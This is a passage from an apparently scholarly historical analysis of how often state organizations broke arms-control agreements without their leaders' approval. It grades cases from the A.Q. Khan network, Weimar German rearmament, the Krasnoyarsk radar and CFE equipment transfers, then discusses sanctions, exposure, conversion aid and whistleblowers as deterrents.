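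Putin raised Pakistan at his first meeting with Bush, in Slovenia on 16 June 2001. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2001), he called the country "just a junta with nuclear weapons" and complained that the West never criticized it. Bush said he would be glad to talk about it, but the conversation moved on to Afghanistan, and the memorandum does not mention Khan. Two weeks before the meeting, the Financial Times had quoted Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, as saying that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency could be spreading technology, possibly to North Korea. The lack of any mention of Khan does not show that Bush was unaware of this concern. The George W. Bush Library (2025) lists a second record from the same afternoon and many later ones.

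These records are also less exact than the Archive's term "verbatim transcripts" suggests. On its memorandum of a 2008 meeting, the National Security Council cautioned that such texts record the notes and recollections of its staff. Bush's sentence about Musharraf is probably close to what he said, but its exact wording is not reliable enough to support an argument.

### Whether leaders could have controlled Khan earlier

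Pakistan reorganized its nuclear command in 2000 by creating the National Command Authority, which had formal control over nuclear weapons. The Strategic Plans Division worked on security, command and control. Musharraf headed both the government and the army, so the three offices that had shared power over Khan no longer pursued different aims. A year later he dismissed Khan from KRL, but at a retirement dinner he praised him for creating Pakistan's nuclear capability "literally out of nothing".

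Khan's dismissal suggests that an earlier leader could have removed him. He protested but could not prevent it, and neither KRL nor the army rebelled. General Karamat had already overruled him in 1998 by choosing the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission to run the nuclear tests. The simplest reform, having someone outside KRL vet its director, would have required very little at any time after 1976.

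Removing Khan would probably have been harder before Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests. Until then, its leaders could not be sure that they had a working bomb, and losing the man who ran enrichment might have delayed it. Afterwards they needed him less. Bhutto says she refused to allow exports, but she did not control the army that guarded the laboratory, so she could not check whether her policy was followed. Musharraf had more power than his civilian predecessors but still moved cautiously. According to a Los Angeles Times report that Cronin and colleagues summarize, he and his spy agency grew suspicious of Khan's dealings in Dubai soon after the 1999 coup, but his hold on power was still weak and Khan was popular. The former officers who gave this account said Musharraf acted against Khan for insubordination and did not know how far the sales went.

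Pakistan could therefore probably have controlled KRL from 1998, and perhaps earlier, but the network became harder to control as it moved abroad. Clary recalls an interview in which Musharraf boasted that his army could account for every bolt of a rifle. When asked how nuclear technology had escaped, Musharraf answered that it was "in computers, on paper and in the minds of people". An audit of KRL in 1988 might have caught surplus parts before they left for Iran, but by 2001 the brokers had copies of the drawings and could order parts without KRL.

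American evidence seems to have done more than Pakistan's new institutions to end the affair. Armitage reportedly presented Musharraf with detailed evidence in October 2003. According to The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*, former CIA officer James Lawler instead credits George Tenet, then the agency's director, who he says showed Musharraf proof that Khan was betraying Pakistan's secrets. Pakistani authorities detained Farooq on 27 November and in January 2004 barred all nuclear weapons scientists from leaving the country.

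The reforms also left gaps. An export control law had been circulating since 2000 but was still a draft when Clary wrote in spring 2004, and the existing regulations exempted agencies of the defence ministry. Pakistan also kept buying in secret. In 2003 Asher Karni, an Israeli dealer living in South Africa, shipped 66 high-speed electrical switches of a kind that can detonate nuclear weapons to a company in Islamabad with long-standing ties to the military. He did not know that American officials had arranged for the manufacturer to disable them. Pakistan's government denied involvement, though some American officials suspected that the officers behind the order had also worked with Khan.

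## How often organizations act without their leaders

The Soviet germ weapons program and A.Q. Khan's network became famous because they were large and alarming, so they are a poor guide to how often organizations break agreements on their own. Less famous cases give a wider view, and the useful facts about each are who decided, who knew, how it became known and which of the five grades fits.

### Germany's secret rearmament

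The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from having tanks, submarines or military aircraft. The army evaded these limits in Soviet Russia through a secret military arrangement that accompanied the Rapallo agreement of 1922, which restored relations between the two countries. According to HistoryNet, German staff officers taught in Soviet academies, aircraft crossed the border at night, and military goods travelled in boxes labelled "farm machinery". The army also ran a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, until 1933.

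Chancellor Joseph Wirth supported the early contacts with Moscow, so the army had some political approval, but the Reichstag, the German parliament, knew nothing. When the subject came up there in 1926, the government admitted that it had backed the aircraft maker Junkers in Russia and said that the relationship had long since ended. *Germany and Soviet* (1928), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, described this admission when a deputy named Künstler made new disclosures two years later. Nationalist newspapers called his disclosures ancient history and accused him of treason for publishing them.

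The navy's leaders had less control over their own secret work. From early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, a logistics officer, managed the navy's "black" funds, about $30 million that came mostly from the sale of scrapped warships. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study that draws on captured German records, reports that the navy's commander, Admiral Paul Behnke, and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, let him spend the money as he chose. Lohmann picked the only inspector who audited the accounts, and the inspector had no authority to question what the money was for.

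Lohmann's superiors agreed at the outset to most of his projects, which included a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, a submarine to be built at Cadiz in Spain and prototypes of military aircraft. He started others without telling even the navy's commander. By about 1926 the money was running low, and he tried to earn more through business. He funded a company that hoped to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. He also founded a bacon exporter to take the British market from the Danes, thinking its refrigerator ships could carry troops in wartime. The bacon company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

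His largest mistake was Phoebus, a film company with a capital of about $1 million, to which he gave more than $2.5 million. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants. To get their signatures on that one, a state-guaranteed loan, he told them that another company would bear any loss, although he had promised that company in writing that it would not have to pay. He later guaranteed two more loans himself, signing in the name of the state.

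A former Phoebus director, apparently out of spite, told the story to a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, who published it in August 1927. The journalist thought the navy was trying to strengthen the political right and missed the treaty violations. The cabinet tried to keep them hidden by pressuring the newspaper and asking party leaders to stay silent. It retired Lohmann on a reduced pension, partly because a court-martial might have revealed the violations.

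After ministers discovered that an officer was exceeding his authority, the cabinet took charge of the secret work from November 1927 instead of ending it. The cabinet set up a commission of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office, which had to approve every secret project. The CIA reports no further abuse of secrecy, but spending on illegal projects rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

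German naval historians later drew the same line between the two periods. A transcript of the Nuremberg trials, published by the website PHDN (1945), includes their outline for a history of the navy. The outline describes the armament work up to the Lohmann case as done "behind the back of the Reich Government", and refers to the government's "tacit approval" for the years from 1928. It runs to 1939, so its writers worked under Hitler and had reason to exaggerate how far the navy had defied the republic's politicians. But Gessler was a member of the government, and he had given Lohmann a free hand. He fits the grade "approved" for the submarines and aircraft, and "deceived" for the film loans.

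### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside a country could help direct the missile defences that the treaty was meant to limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and facing northeast across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

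The Soviet government approved the site in September 1979 as part of a plan for a new series of radars, according to Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* (2003). Officials hoped to avoid trouble by calling it a space-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed anywhere. It would have tracked satellites, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

The armed forces had pushed for the inland site, mainly to save money. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff had the decisive influence after a long internal debate. Norilsk, in the far north, was one site the treaty permitted, but it had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The decision is a good example of what Graham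 Allison described, in which an organization shapes a choice that the leadership then approves. Krepon suspects, though he calls this speculative, that something similar happened with the cruise missiles that later broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He suggests that the General Staff wanted back what Gorbachev had conceded, and that Vladimir Putin agreed.

On 23 October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He added that it had taken the leadership "some time" to learn the whole truth. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) interpreted this as implying that the military had misled the civilian leaders. An earlier Los Angeles Times report of the same speech, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, said the leadership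 had acknowledged knowing of the violation for some time. Readers of the two reports could have reached opposite conclusions about who was to blame.

Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official whose notes also cover the germ weapons program, wrote in a reference note on 24 December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, in the translation at the National Security Archive. In September 1987 a group that included members of the American Congress visited the site and took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year.

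Shevardnadze himself signed a memo of 21 November 1987, which the National Security Archive published in translation as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister; Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry; and the head of the KGB also signed it. They proposed, as a last resort, dismantling the radar's equipment if the Americans promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. They also dismissed "all other" American accusations as biased, which suggests that they knew this one was sound.

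Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls Shevardnadze's claim dubious because of this memo. The memo shows that Shevardnadze knew about the dispute but doesn't prove he knew what the radar was for. Still, if he had thought it had a legitimate purpose, he would have had little reason to offer to dismantle it. According to White House notes, he made the same offer in another conversation and said that dismantling the radar would be a pity, since it could serve peaceful purposes. Soviet leaders could get something in return for removing the radar only as long as they did not admit that they had to remove it anyway.

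The leadership of 1979 therefore approved the violation, and Gorbachev's leadership tolerated it from November 1987 at the latest. If the military deceived Gorbachev, it could only have done so in his first two and a half years or so. In September 1989 he promised President George Bush that the radar would come down without conditions, which drew complaints, apparently from the military, that the promise neglected Soviet interests. Dismantling had begun by the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

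### Tanks moved out of reach

On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. While diplomats negotiated, the Soviet armed forces moved equipment east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. According to a history of the treaty at the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles inside the zone fell 55%, from 141,780 in July 1988 to 63,870 on the day before the signing. The armed forces had destroyed, exported or converted some of the missing weapons. Many others survived in Asia, including nearly 17,000 tanks, according to American officials quoted in *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

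*The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate committee report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the transfers partly to the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. As a result, the treaty would require the Soviet Union to destroy about 23,000 pieces, when American officials had predicted some 100,000. The transfers were a way around the treaty, but they were legal because it did not yet exist. They looked like cheating in Western capitals, but the Soviet political leadership knew about them and had approved them. Shevardnadze had listed them in a letter to James Baker, the American secretary of state, on 13 October 1990.

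The armed forces also reassigned units within the zone, which was harder to defend. They transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces, which together held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Soviet diplomats argued that none of this equipment counted because the treaty did not cover naval units. With other transfers, including 1,791 armoured vehicles for the nuclear missile forces, the uncounted equipment came to 6,289 items, according to another part of the Federation of American Scientists' history.

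The generals may not have kept their own diplomats informed. In early October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told other delegations in Vienna to expect about 1,600 units and sites that inspectors could visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the data his government handed over in November listed fewer than 1,000. Either the General Staff had not kept him up to date or he was misleading the other delegations, though his government had little to gain from figures that looked dishonest the day before a summit.

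In December the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow, where Yazov refused to change anything. Baker announced in February 1991 that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. American officials disagreed about what the Soviet generals wanted. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the Pentagon tended to see "plain old chiseling" by a military that had gained influence in Moscow. Others thought the General Staff was protesting the exclusion of naval forces from the treaty, which the United States had demanded. Some observers suspected the officers wanted to stop the treaty altogether. That fits less well with Moscow's later conduct, which Wilcox (2020) describes in *The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* as "amazing persistence" with the agreement until 2015.

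In March the new foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, was still asking Baker to accept the transfers. In late May, Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington with a compromise. The units would stay in the navy, but their equipment would count, and the Soviet Union would remove as many tanks, vehicles and guns from other units. Diplomats settled the details within weeks.

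Lunev, in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, adds that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev "not to come home without this problem being resolved", while Yazov told him he would agree only over his dead body. Lunev was a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, but he gives no source for the order, and the treaty history attributes the dead-body remark to Woolsey, so the anecdote may be garbled. Even without it, the dates show that the dispute lasted six months while Gorbachev let the generals' position stand, and ended soon after he intervened. The naval transfers are best graded "probably tolerated". The generals gave way when the dispute was over tanks that other states could count and their president badly wanted the treaty.

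### South Korea, Taiwan and Iran

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state nuclear research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring it. Researchers had also separated plutonium in 1982. The experiments produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, averaging roughly 10% enrichment and reaching 77% at most, and about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than ten thousand times the amount separated.

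The government said that the scientists had acted on their own and that it had learned of the experiments only while preparing a fuller declaration under a new inspection agreement. The quantities were consistent with scientific curiosity, and the government reported the experiments itself. But South Korea had run a secret weapons program in the 1970s, so an official in 1982 might have had reasons not to ask what the chemists were doing. If the government's account is true, the nearest grade is "deceived", although the scientists may not have had to lie because nobody asked. In November 2004 the IAEA's board criticized the failure to report the work but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council.

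Taiwan's government assured Washington in 1976 that it would not acquire the means to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. But work continued at its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which had close ties to the military, and by 1987 the institute was building an extraction facility. Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, told the CIA about this and defected to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, closed the program under American pressure.

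Chang says Chiang wanted Taiwan to be able to build a bomb quickly but not to build one, which would count as approval in outline. Chang has also said he heard that some generals had set up a separate chain of command to speed up the work. If so, they were bypassing their president. But this is hearsay from a man who has had to justify his defection, and the program's rapid closure under Lee suggests that the generals could not protect it without a president's support.

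The Iranian case is still in dispute. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a secret weapons program in 2003, and many of the program's scientists kept working for the defence ministry. In February 2025 American officials told reporters that a secret team of scientists was exploring a faster, cruder way to build a bomb in case the leadership decided to have one. The next month Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003.

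Both statements can be true if the scientists were making a bomb quicker to build before anyone had decided to build one. Khamenei may have asked for that option, allowed the work without requesting it, or not known about it. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it claimed that the scientists had made concrete progress on weapon components. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. Most of the public evidence for the scientists' work comes from Israeli and American officials, whose governments both bombed Iran that month, and no public document shows who authorized the work, so the case cannot be graded.

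### Programs driven from the top

In some states the leader's role is much clearer. Saddam Hussein expanded Iraq's secret enrichment work after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and he put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the weapons industry. Inspectors uncovered the enrichment program after the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

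After Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's program in December 2003, the equipment he had bought from Khan was being shipped out within weeks. North Korea's leaders expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, and they have never blamed a subordinate for the program. In all three countries the work began, stopped or continued according to the ruler's wishes, as the unitary view predicts. All three were also personal dictatorships, where an official who ran an unapproved weapons project would have risked his life.

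### The cases side by side

The table adds the four main cases from earlier in the account. It leaves out the false messages that the FBI and the US Army sent to Moscow because they involved no weapons.

| Case | Who decided, and who knew | How it came out | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| German army in Soviet Russia, 1920s | Army command, with some ministers | Press and parliament, 1926 and 1928 | Approved |
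| Lohmann's naval projects, 1923–27 | Lohmann, whose superiors knew of most projects | Spiteful former colleague and a journalist | Approved in outline, deceived about the rest |
| German secret rearmament, 1928–33 | The cabinet, through its commission | Captured records | Approved |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1979–89 | Soviet government, on military advice | American complaints, then an admission | Approved, later tolerated |
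| Soviet equipment moved beyond the Urals, 1988–90 | Armed forces, and the foreign minister knew | Soviet figures | Approved, and legal |
| Soviet units moved to the navy, 1990–91 | Armed forces, possibly without telling the diplomats | Treaty data exchange | Probably tolerated |
| South Korean experiments, 1982 and 2000 | Institute staff, by the government's account | The government's own declaration | Deceived, if the government is right |
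| Taiwanese plutonium work, 1976–88 | Military and scientists, probably with the president | Defector working for the CIA | Probably approved |
| Iranian weapons research, 2020s | Disputed | Foreign intelligence | Contested |
| Iraqi nuclear program, 1980s–1991 | Saddam Hussein | Inspectors after a war | Ordered |
| Libyan nuclear program, to 2003 | Gaddafi | Intercepted cargo and a confession | Ordered |
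| North Korean nuclear program | The ruling Kim family | Inspectors, then open tests | Ordered |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1971–91 | Central Committee, then a small circle of officials | Defector | Approved, later tolerated |
| Russian germ weapons from 1992 | Military officials, against a decree | Defectors | Defied, later tolerated |
| CIA shellfish toxin, 1970–75 | A few CIA scientists | Internal review | Defied |
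| Khan's sales to Libya, 1997–2003 | Khan and his partners | Intercepted cargo and the customer | Probably deceived |

By a strict count, subordinates defied an order in two of the 16 cases (13%). In two more, Lohmann's and Khan's, an official probably deceived his superiors, which raises the share to 25%. The total reaches seven cases (44%) if the South Korean government's account is true and if Iran's scientists and the Soviet General Staff went further than their leaders intended.

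Splitting the cases differently would change these shares too. Khan's sales to Iran and North Korea could have rows of their own, and Germany could have one row instead of three.

### Why these shares are not a rate

The table includes only exposed violations, and nobody knows whether unauthorized ones are easier or harder to expose than authorized ones. Suppose it lists four unauthorized violations and twelve that a leader ordered, approved or tolerated. If foreigners and journalists discover 40% of authorized violations but only 20% of unauthorized ones, because a few scientists with a jar are harder to spot than a factory, then there were really 30 authorized and 20 unauthorized violations, and 40% of the total were unauthorized. If the discovery rates are reversed, because a leader's own auditors help to find unauthorized work, then there were 60 authorized and 10 unauthorized violations,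 and the unauthorized share is 14%.

Leaders also falsely claim ignorance, and catching them takes unusual luck. Shevardnadze's version of the Krasnoyarsk story might still be accepted if Katayev had not kept papers that later reached an archive in California. Nobody has tested South Korea's claim against records of that kind. Conversely, a leader who repeated a false report in good faith will look like a liar until somebody finds the report. Naval historians writing under Hitler preferred to say that the navy had acted alone.

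The records historians can read depend on what has happened to each state. German records became available because Germany lost a war, some Soviet ones because the Soviet Union collapsed, and the American toxin case became known because senators held hearings. The 16 cases come from ten states, but half the cases are from Germany and the Soviet Union or Russia. China, France and Israel do not appear as violators. This may be because their files are closed, or because China and France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 and Israel never joined.

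Even if these 16 violations had been chosen at random, finding that four were unauthorized would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 52% for the true share. The real uncertainty is wider because the sample was not random, but made up of cases historians found interesting.

The cases show that organizations sometimes carry on without their leaders. The toxin and the Russian institutes are both fairly well documented, one in a democracy and the other in a state that was trying to become one. The cases don't show that this is common. They do suggest that simply dividing violations into authorized and unauthorized would misdescribe many of them. Seven of the 16 fall wholly under "approved" or "tolerated", and in several others the grade changed along the way.

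A proper estimate would have to start from a set of arms agreements instead of from scandals. Researchers would list every laboratory, service or agency whose work each agreement restricted, before looking at whether any of them cheated. They would then follow each organization year by year, including the many that complied. This would give a second figure that the table cannot supply, the yearly chance that an organization under a ban breaks it without permission. If 200 organizations each spent 20 years under such bans and eight of them began unauthorized violations, the chance would be eight in 4,000, or 0.2% a year.

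For each violation, the researchers would record what the leader knew at each date and what kind of document supports that finding, and they could answer "unknown." Two people would grade every case separately and publish their disagreements. Matthew Kroenig's data on nuclear transfers include no such grades.

Researchers could estimate how many violations remain undiscovered by comparing two sources. Suppose foreign intelligence found ten violations in a group of countries and the countries' own audits found eight, with four on both lists. Intelligence found half of the violations the auditors found, so if it found half of all violations, there were 20 in total. The two lists contain 14 different violations, which leaves six undiscovered. The method assumes that the sources are independent, but they often aren't, since spies recruit the same insiders who talk to auditors. This makes the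 lists overlap more, so the true number is higher than the estimate.

Any estimate of how often organizations act without their leaders would have to start with countries whose records are mostly open, such as the United States and Britain, and with decades old enough that officials have released the files. That rate would apply to states with auditors, courts and a free press, and it would probably be too low for states without them, such as the Soviet Union.

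## What deters an organization that its leader does not control

A government that suspects another state of breaking a treaty usually threatens sanctions, lost aid or a cancelled summit. These penalties fall mostly on the leader and the economy, and they can work when the leader decides whether to comply. In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker told Tariq Aziz of Iraq that the American people would demand revenge if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction on American troops. He said in Frontline's interview *James Baker* that he had wanted the Iraqis to think of nuclear weapons, and that he believed this was why they did not use their chemical and biological ones. He offered no Iraqi evidence for that, but he was threatening a ruler who controlled the weapons. When he raised the Soviet germ weapons with Gorbachev, he could not be sure that any threat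 he made would affect the people running the program.

### Why heavier sanctions may not work

Extending the earlier calculation of time horizons shows when a threat against the state fails. In that example, a secret program pays 100 after ten years to those still in place, and each year there is a 5% chance that a foreign government exposes the program, which ends it. The leader would lose 100 from exposure and already wants to stop. The organization would lose 30 and expects a net gain of about 38. If foreign governments double the sanctions, the leader's expected loss doubles, but the organization's expected gain does not change.

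Suppose instead that the leader can pass on 30% of any penalty through budget cuts. The organization stops only when its own losses exceed about 135, so the sanctions would have to impose a loss of about 450 on the leader instead of 100. Heavier sanctions can still persuade a leader to stop a program he has tolerated to avoid a quarrel with his generals, but only if he can win that quarrel.

Raising the chance of exposure does more. The table gives the organization's expected gain minus its expected loss.

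| Yearly chance of exposure | Organization loses 30 if exposed | Organization loses 100 if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +38 | +13 |
| 10% | +11 | −31 |
| 15% | −6 | −58 |

Raising the annual chance of exposure from 5% to 15% lowers the organization's result from +38 to −6, even with the penalty for exposure held at 30. Raising the penalty to 100 while the chance stays at 5% lowers the result only to +13. The chance has the larger effect because exposure ends the payoff as well as bringing the penalty. About 33 of the 44 units lost when the chance rises to 15% are payoff the organization no longer expects to receive. With the penalty at 30, it breaks even at an annual chance of about 13%.

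This suggests that governments should put more effort into finding violations than into threatening heavier penalties. The result depends on the assumed numbers, though. If the program paid off after five years instead of ten, the organization would be 24 ahead even at 15%. If the payoff were 200, it would be 10 ahead. The most doubtful assumption is that exposure ends the program. If the work carries on and the organization loses 30 each time it is exposed, it is 41 ahead at 15%. Russia's military institutes after 1992 are closer to this case, because foreign governments accused them but could not get in.

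The 5% break-even point is close to the rate for the Soviet program, whose first senior defector came eighteen years after the expansion of 1971. That is one exposure in eighteen years, or about 5.6% a year. But a single event is compatible with any yearly chance of exposure from about 0.1% to 20%, so the break-even point is not a reliable estimate for real programs.

### Quiet protest or public exposure

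By the end of 1989 the British and American governments had the testimony of Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector from Biopreparat, but they kept it quiet. President George Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December and, according to Hoffman, did not mention the program. Baker raised it the following May in a car with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, because they were alone there.

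Some British officials apparently wanted to go further. The blog post *White House aided Moscow* (2014) quotes the book *Germs* as saying that the British were eager to expose the Soviet lies, perhaps by putting Pasechnik in a television documentary. But more than three years after he arrived, The Spectator (1993) wrote that the British press had never printed his name.

Those who opposed accusing the Soviet Union publicly thought Gorbachev was worth protecting. Records published by the National Security Archive (2010) show that the Washington summit of June 1990 made American officials realize how much political pressure he faced at home. He was also cutting nuclear and conventional arms, and a public accusation could have helped Soviet officials who thought he had already conceded too much.

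Publicizing a violation has other drawbacks, whoever the leader is. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but fear giving away how they found out. Publicity can also weaken the treaty, because a state that learns of a rival's germ weapons may want its own, and a state that learns many members cheat may expect less blame for cheating too. On this reasoning, a government should publicize a violation if doing so will end it, and may do better to conceal one that it cannot stop and that others might copy.

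Quiet protest is weak because the complaint may go to the people who are hiding the violation. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) wrote the reply to the joint protest of May 1990. Alibek delivered the reply to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, who reportedly told him that he knew none of it was true. Because the protest was secret, it brought Karpov's ministry no new allies in its dispute with the defence ministry. Quiet exposure also does the organization almost no harm. If exposure neither ends the program nor brings any penalty, the organization in the example is 82 ahead.

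The Krasnoyarsk radar is some evidence that publicity can end a violation, since Gorbachev gave it up after an open dispute. But a radar is hard to deny once people have photographs of it, and Soviet leaders could hope for American concessions in return for giving it up, which they could not do with germ weapons.

Quiet protest had some effect. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, eight months after the first protest. Baker told Frontline that Shevardnadze had come back to him and said that the Soviets were distressed and embarrassed to learn of some activity, that it would stop, and that the Americans could inspect the sites. If Baker is right, Shevardnadze conceded more in private than in his official talking points of August 1990, which were a complete denial. But Baker said his recollection was vague, and he dated his first approach several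 months later than the documents show.

The two governments could also have given Gorbachev a private deadline, after which they would publish their evidence. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* proposes equipping international organizations to keep secrets so that they can analyse and act on sensitive information without releasing it widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency could do this for a nuclear program, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate to receive the evidence.

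Sparing Gorbachev public criticism was defensible in May 1990, when nobody knew how he would respond to a private approach. It was harder to defend after the January 1991 visits deepened the experts' suspicions, yet Western leaders kept their protests private until July.

### Paying for access

Western governments gained more lasting access to Biopreparat's institutes and the agriculture ministry's sites by funding their conversion to civilian work. Western officials also worried that unemployed weapons scientists would take the first foreign offer they received. Leitenberg found that virtually no weapons knowledge or material seems to have spread from the program, though the aid may not be the reason.

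Conversion aid avoids the main problem with sanctions because it goes to the organization itself. In the example, the organization expects a net gain of 38 from continuing, so an offer of more than 38 should persuade it to stop. The Biopreparat institutes had lost their military customer and were cheap to persuade, and some might have turned to civilian work without Western help.

Paying a violator has drawbacks. Many directors who had run the illegal work kept their posts, so the money supported people who might know how to restart it. Aid can also reward obstruction. According to Waller in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of chemical and biological disarmament, first asked for $600 million from abroad to destroy Russia's chemical weapons and then for $1 billion. By the end of 1993 he had almost nothing to show for the tens of millions the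 United States had provided. He also proposed a $30 million laboratory in Moscow to study the problem, but American officials reportedly saw it as a comfortable job for him.

The aid did not open the military institutes, which the defence ministry still funded. The Trilateral Statement of 1992 included plans for cooperation on biological defence, which might have given the institutes something to gain, but the three governments never carried them out.

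Baker's answer was to withhold money. He told Frontline that if Russia was keeping inspectors out of suspect military sites, there was "absolutely no excuse" for it, and the United States should reconsider its economic support, including through the International Monetary Fund. He admitted that he did not know whether Russia was doing so. But the finance ministry and the public would have felt the loss of a loan long before the institute at Kirov did. A cut can also harm the wrong program. In April 2002 the American government declined to certify that Russia was meeting its BWC obligations, which hampered the Defense Department's own effort to reduce the threat from Russian weapons.

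### What insiders can reveal

Satellite photographs of a laboratory don't show the purpose of the work inside. Western governments had gathered much intelligence on the Soviet germ weapons program by the mid-1980s, but their leaders did not confront Gorbachev until they had Pasechnik's testimony. Alibek, who defected three years after him, writes that his debriefings gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the program.

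Insiders also make inspections more useful. In January 1991, at the Leningrad institute that Pasechnik had directed, Soviet hosts told inspectors that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt and that the explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects. Without Pasechnik's testimony, the inspectors would have found it much harder to challenge these explanations. Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the inspectors.

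A program with thousands of employees could become much riskier if its staff were only slightly more willing to talk. Biopreparat had about 25,000 staff, by Urban's figure. If about 0.7% of them knew the real purpose of the work, the same share as at its virus institute, some 180 people could have given a full account. If each of them had just a 1 in 1,700 chance of speaking out in a given year, there would be a 10% chance that at least one did. Combined with the 5% chance of exposure from other sources, that makes 14.5%, and the organization in the example would be about 5 behind.

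Officials who want a program to continue therefore have good reason to punish people who speak out. Vil Mirzayanov was a scientist at a secret Moscow laboratory that developed chemical weapons, including a new nerve agent called Novichok. In September 1992 he and another scientist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the Novichok program was continuing. The Security Ministry, which had taken over internal security from the KGB, arrested him for revealing state secrets. He spent 11 days in prison before reform-minded leaders in parliament secured his release, and then lived under house arrest. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that retroactively made the disclosures a crime. According to Waller, the case had not come to trial by early December.

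The charge partly confirmed Mirzayanov's claims, since he could not have betrayed a secret program that did not exist. Waller argues that the government could easily have exposed him as a fraud if he had been lying. The army was even less consistent with Vladimir Petrenko, a former officer who described chemical experiments of the early 1980s, reportedly calling him a fabricator while accusing him of revealing secrets. Similarly, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia has made it a crime to divulge information about its old offensive germ weapons program, while its officials either refuse to discuss the program or deny that it existed.

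The decree also affects how to judge Chernomyrdin's role. Waller believes that Russia's elected leaders had apparently not known about Novichok. But by March 1993, two months after Russia signed the treaty banning chemical weapons, the prime minister had heard the allegation and used his power against the man who made it. He may have thought he was protecting legitimate military secrets, but from that month on, "tolerated" describes his role better than "deceived".

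Legal immunity helped other insiders speak out, at least for a while. Vladimir Uglev, one of the chief designers of the new weapons, was also a local councillor, and he relied on his immunity as an elected official when he published an article about the program in early 1993. He lost his job and came under criminal investigation anyway. Petrenko was a councillor too, and the managers of the laboratory where he had served asked its scientists to pass a resolution calling on the council to lift his immunity. His accusers said the vote against him was unanimous, but his supporters said 800 of the 1,100 voters backed him.

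Waller wanted the United States to make all its chemical disarmament aid conditional on Russia respecting the scientists' rights, and to treat any prosecution of them as a sign that Russia was hiding illegal work. He was campaigning for the scientists, and his evidence comes largely from them and from the press. But his proposal has an advantage over ordinary sanctions, because some of the aid supported General Kuntsevich's projects. Withholding the $30 million for the laboratory would have hurt him in a way that a cut in general loans would not.

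### Controls that a leader can impose at home

Independent auditors are the simplest control, provided that the people they audit do not choose them. The abuse of the German navy's secret funds stopped once the cabinet no longer relied on an inspector whom Captain Walter Lohmann had picked. Auditors are less useful against small violations. The CIA's jar of shellfish toxin cost almost nothing to keep, so it would not have appeared in any account.

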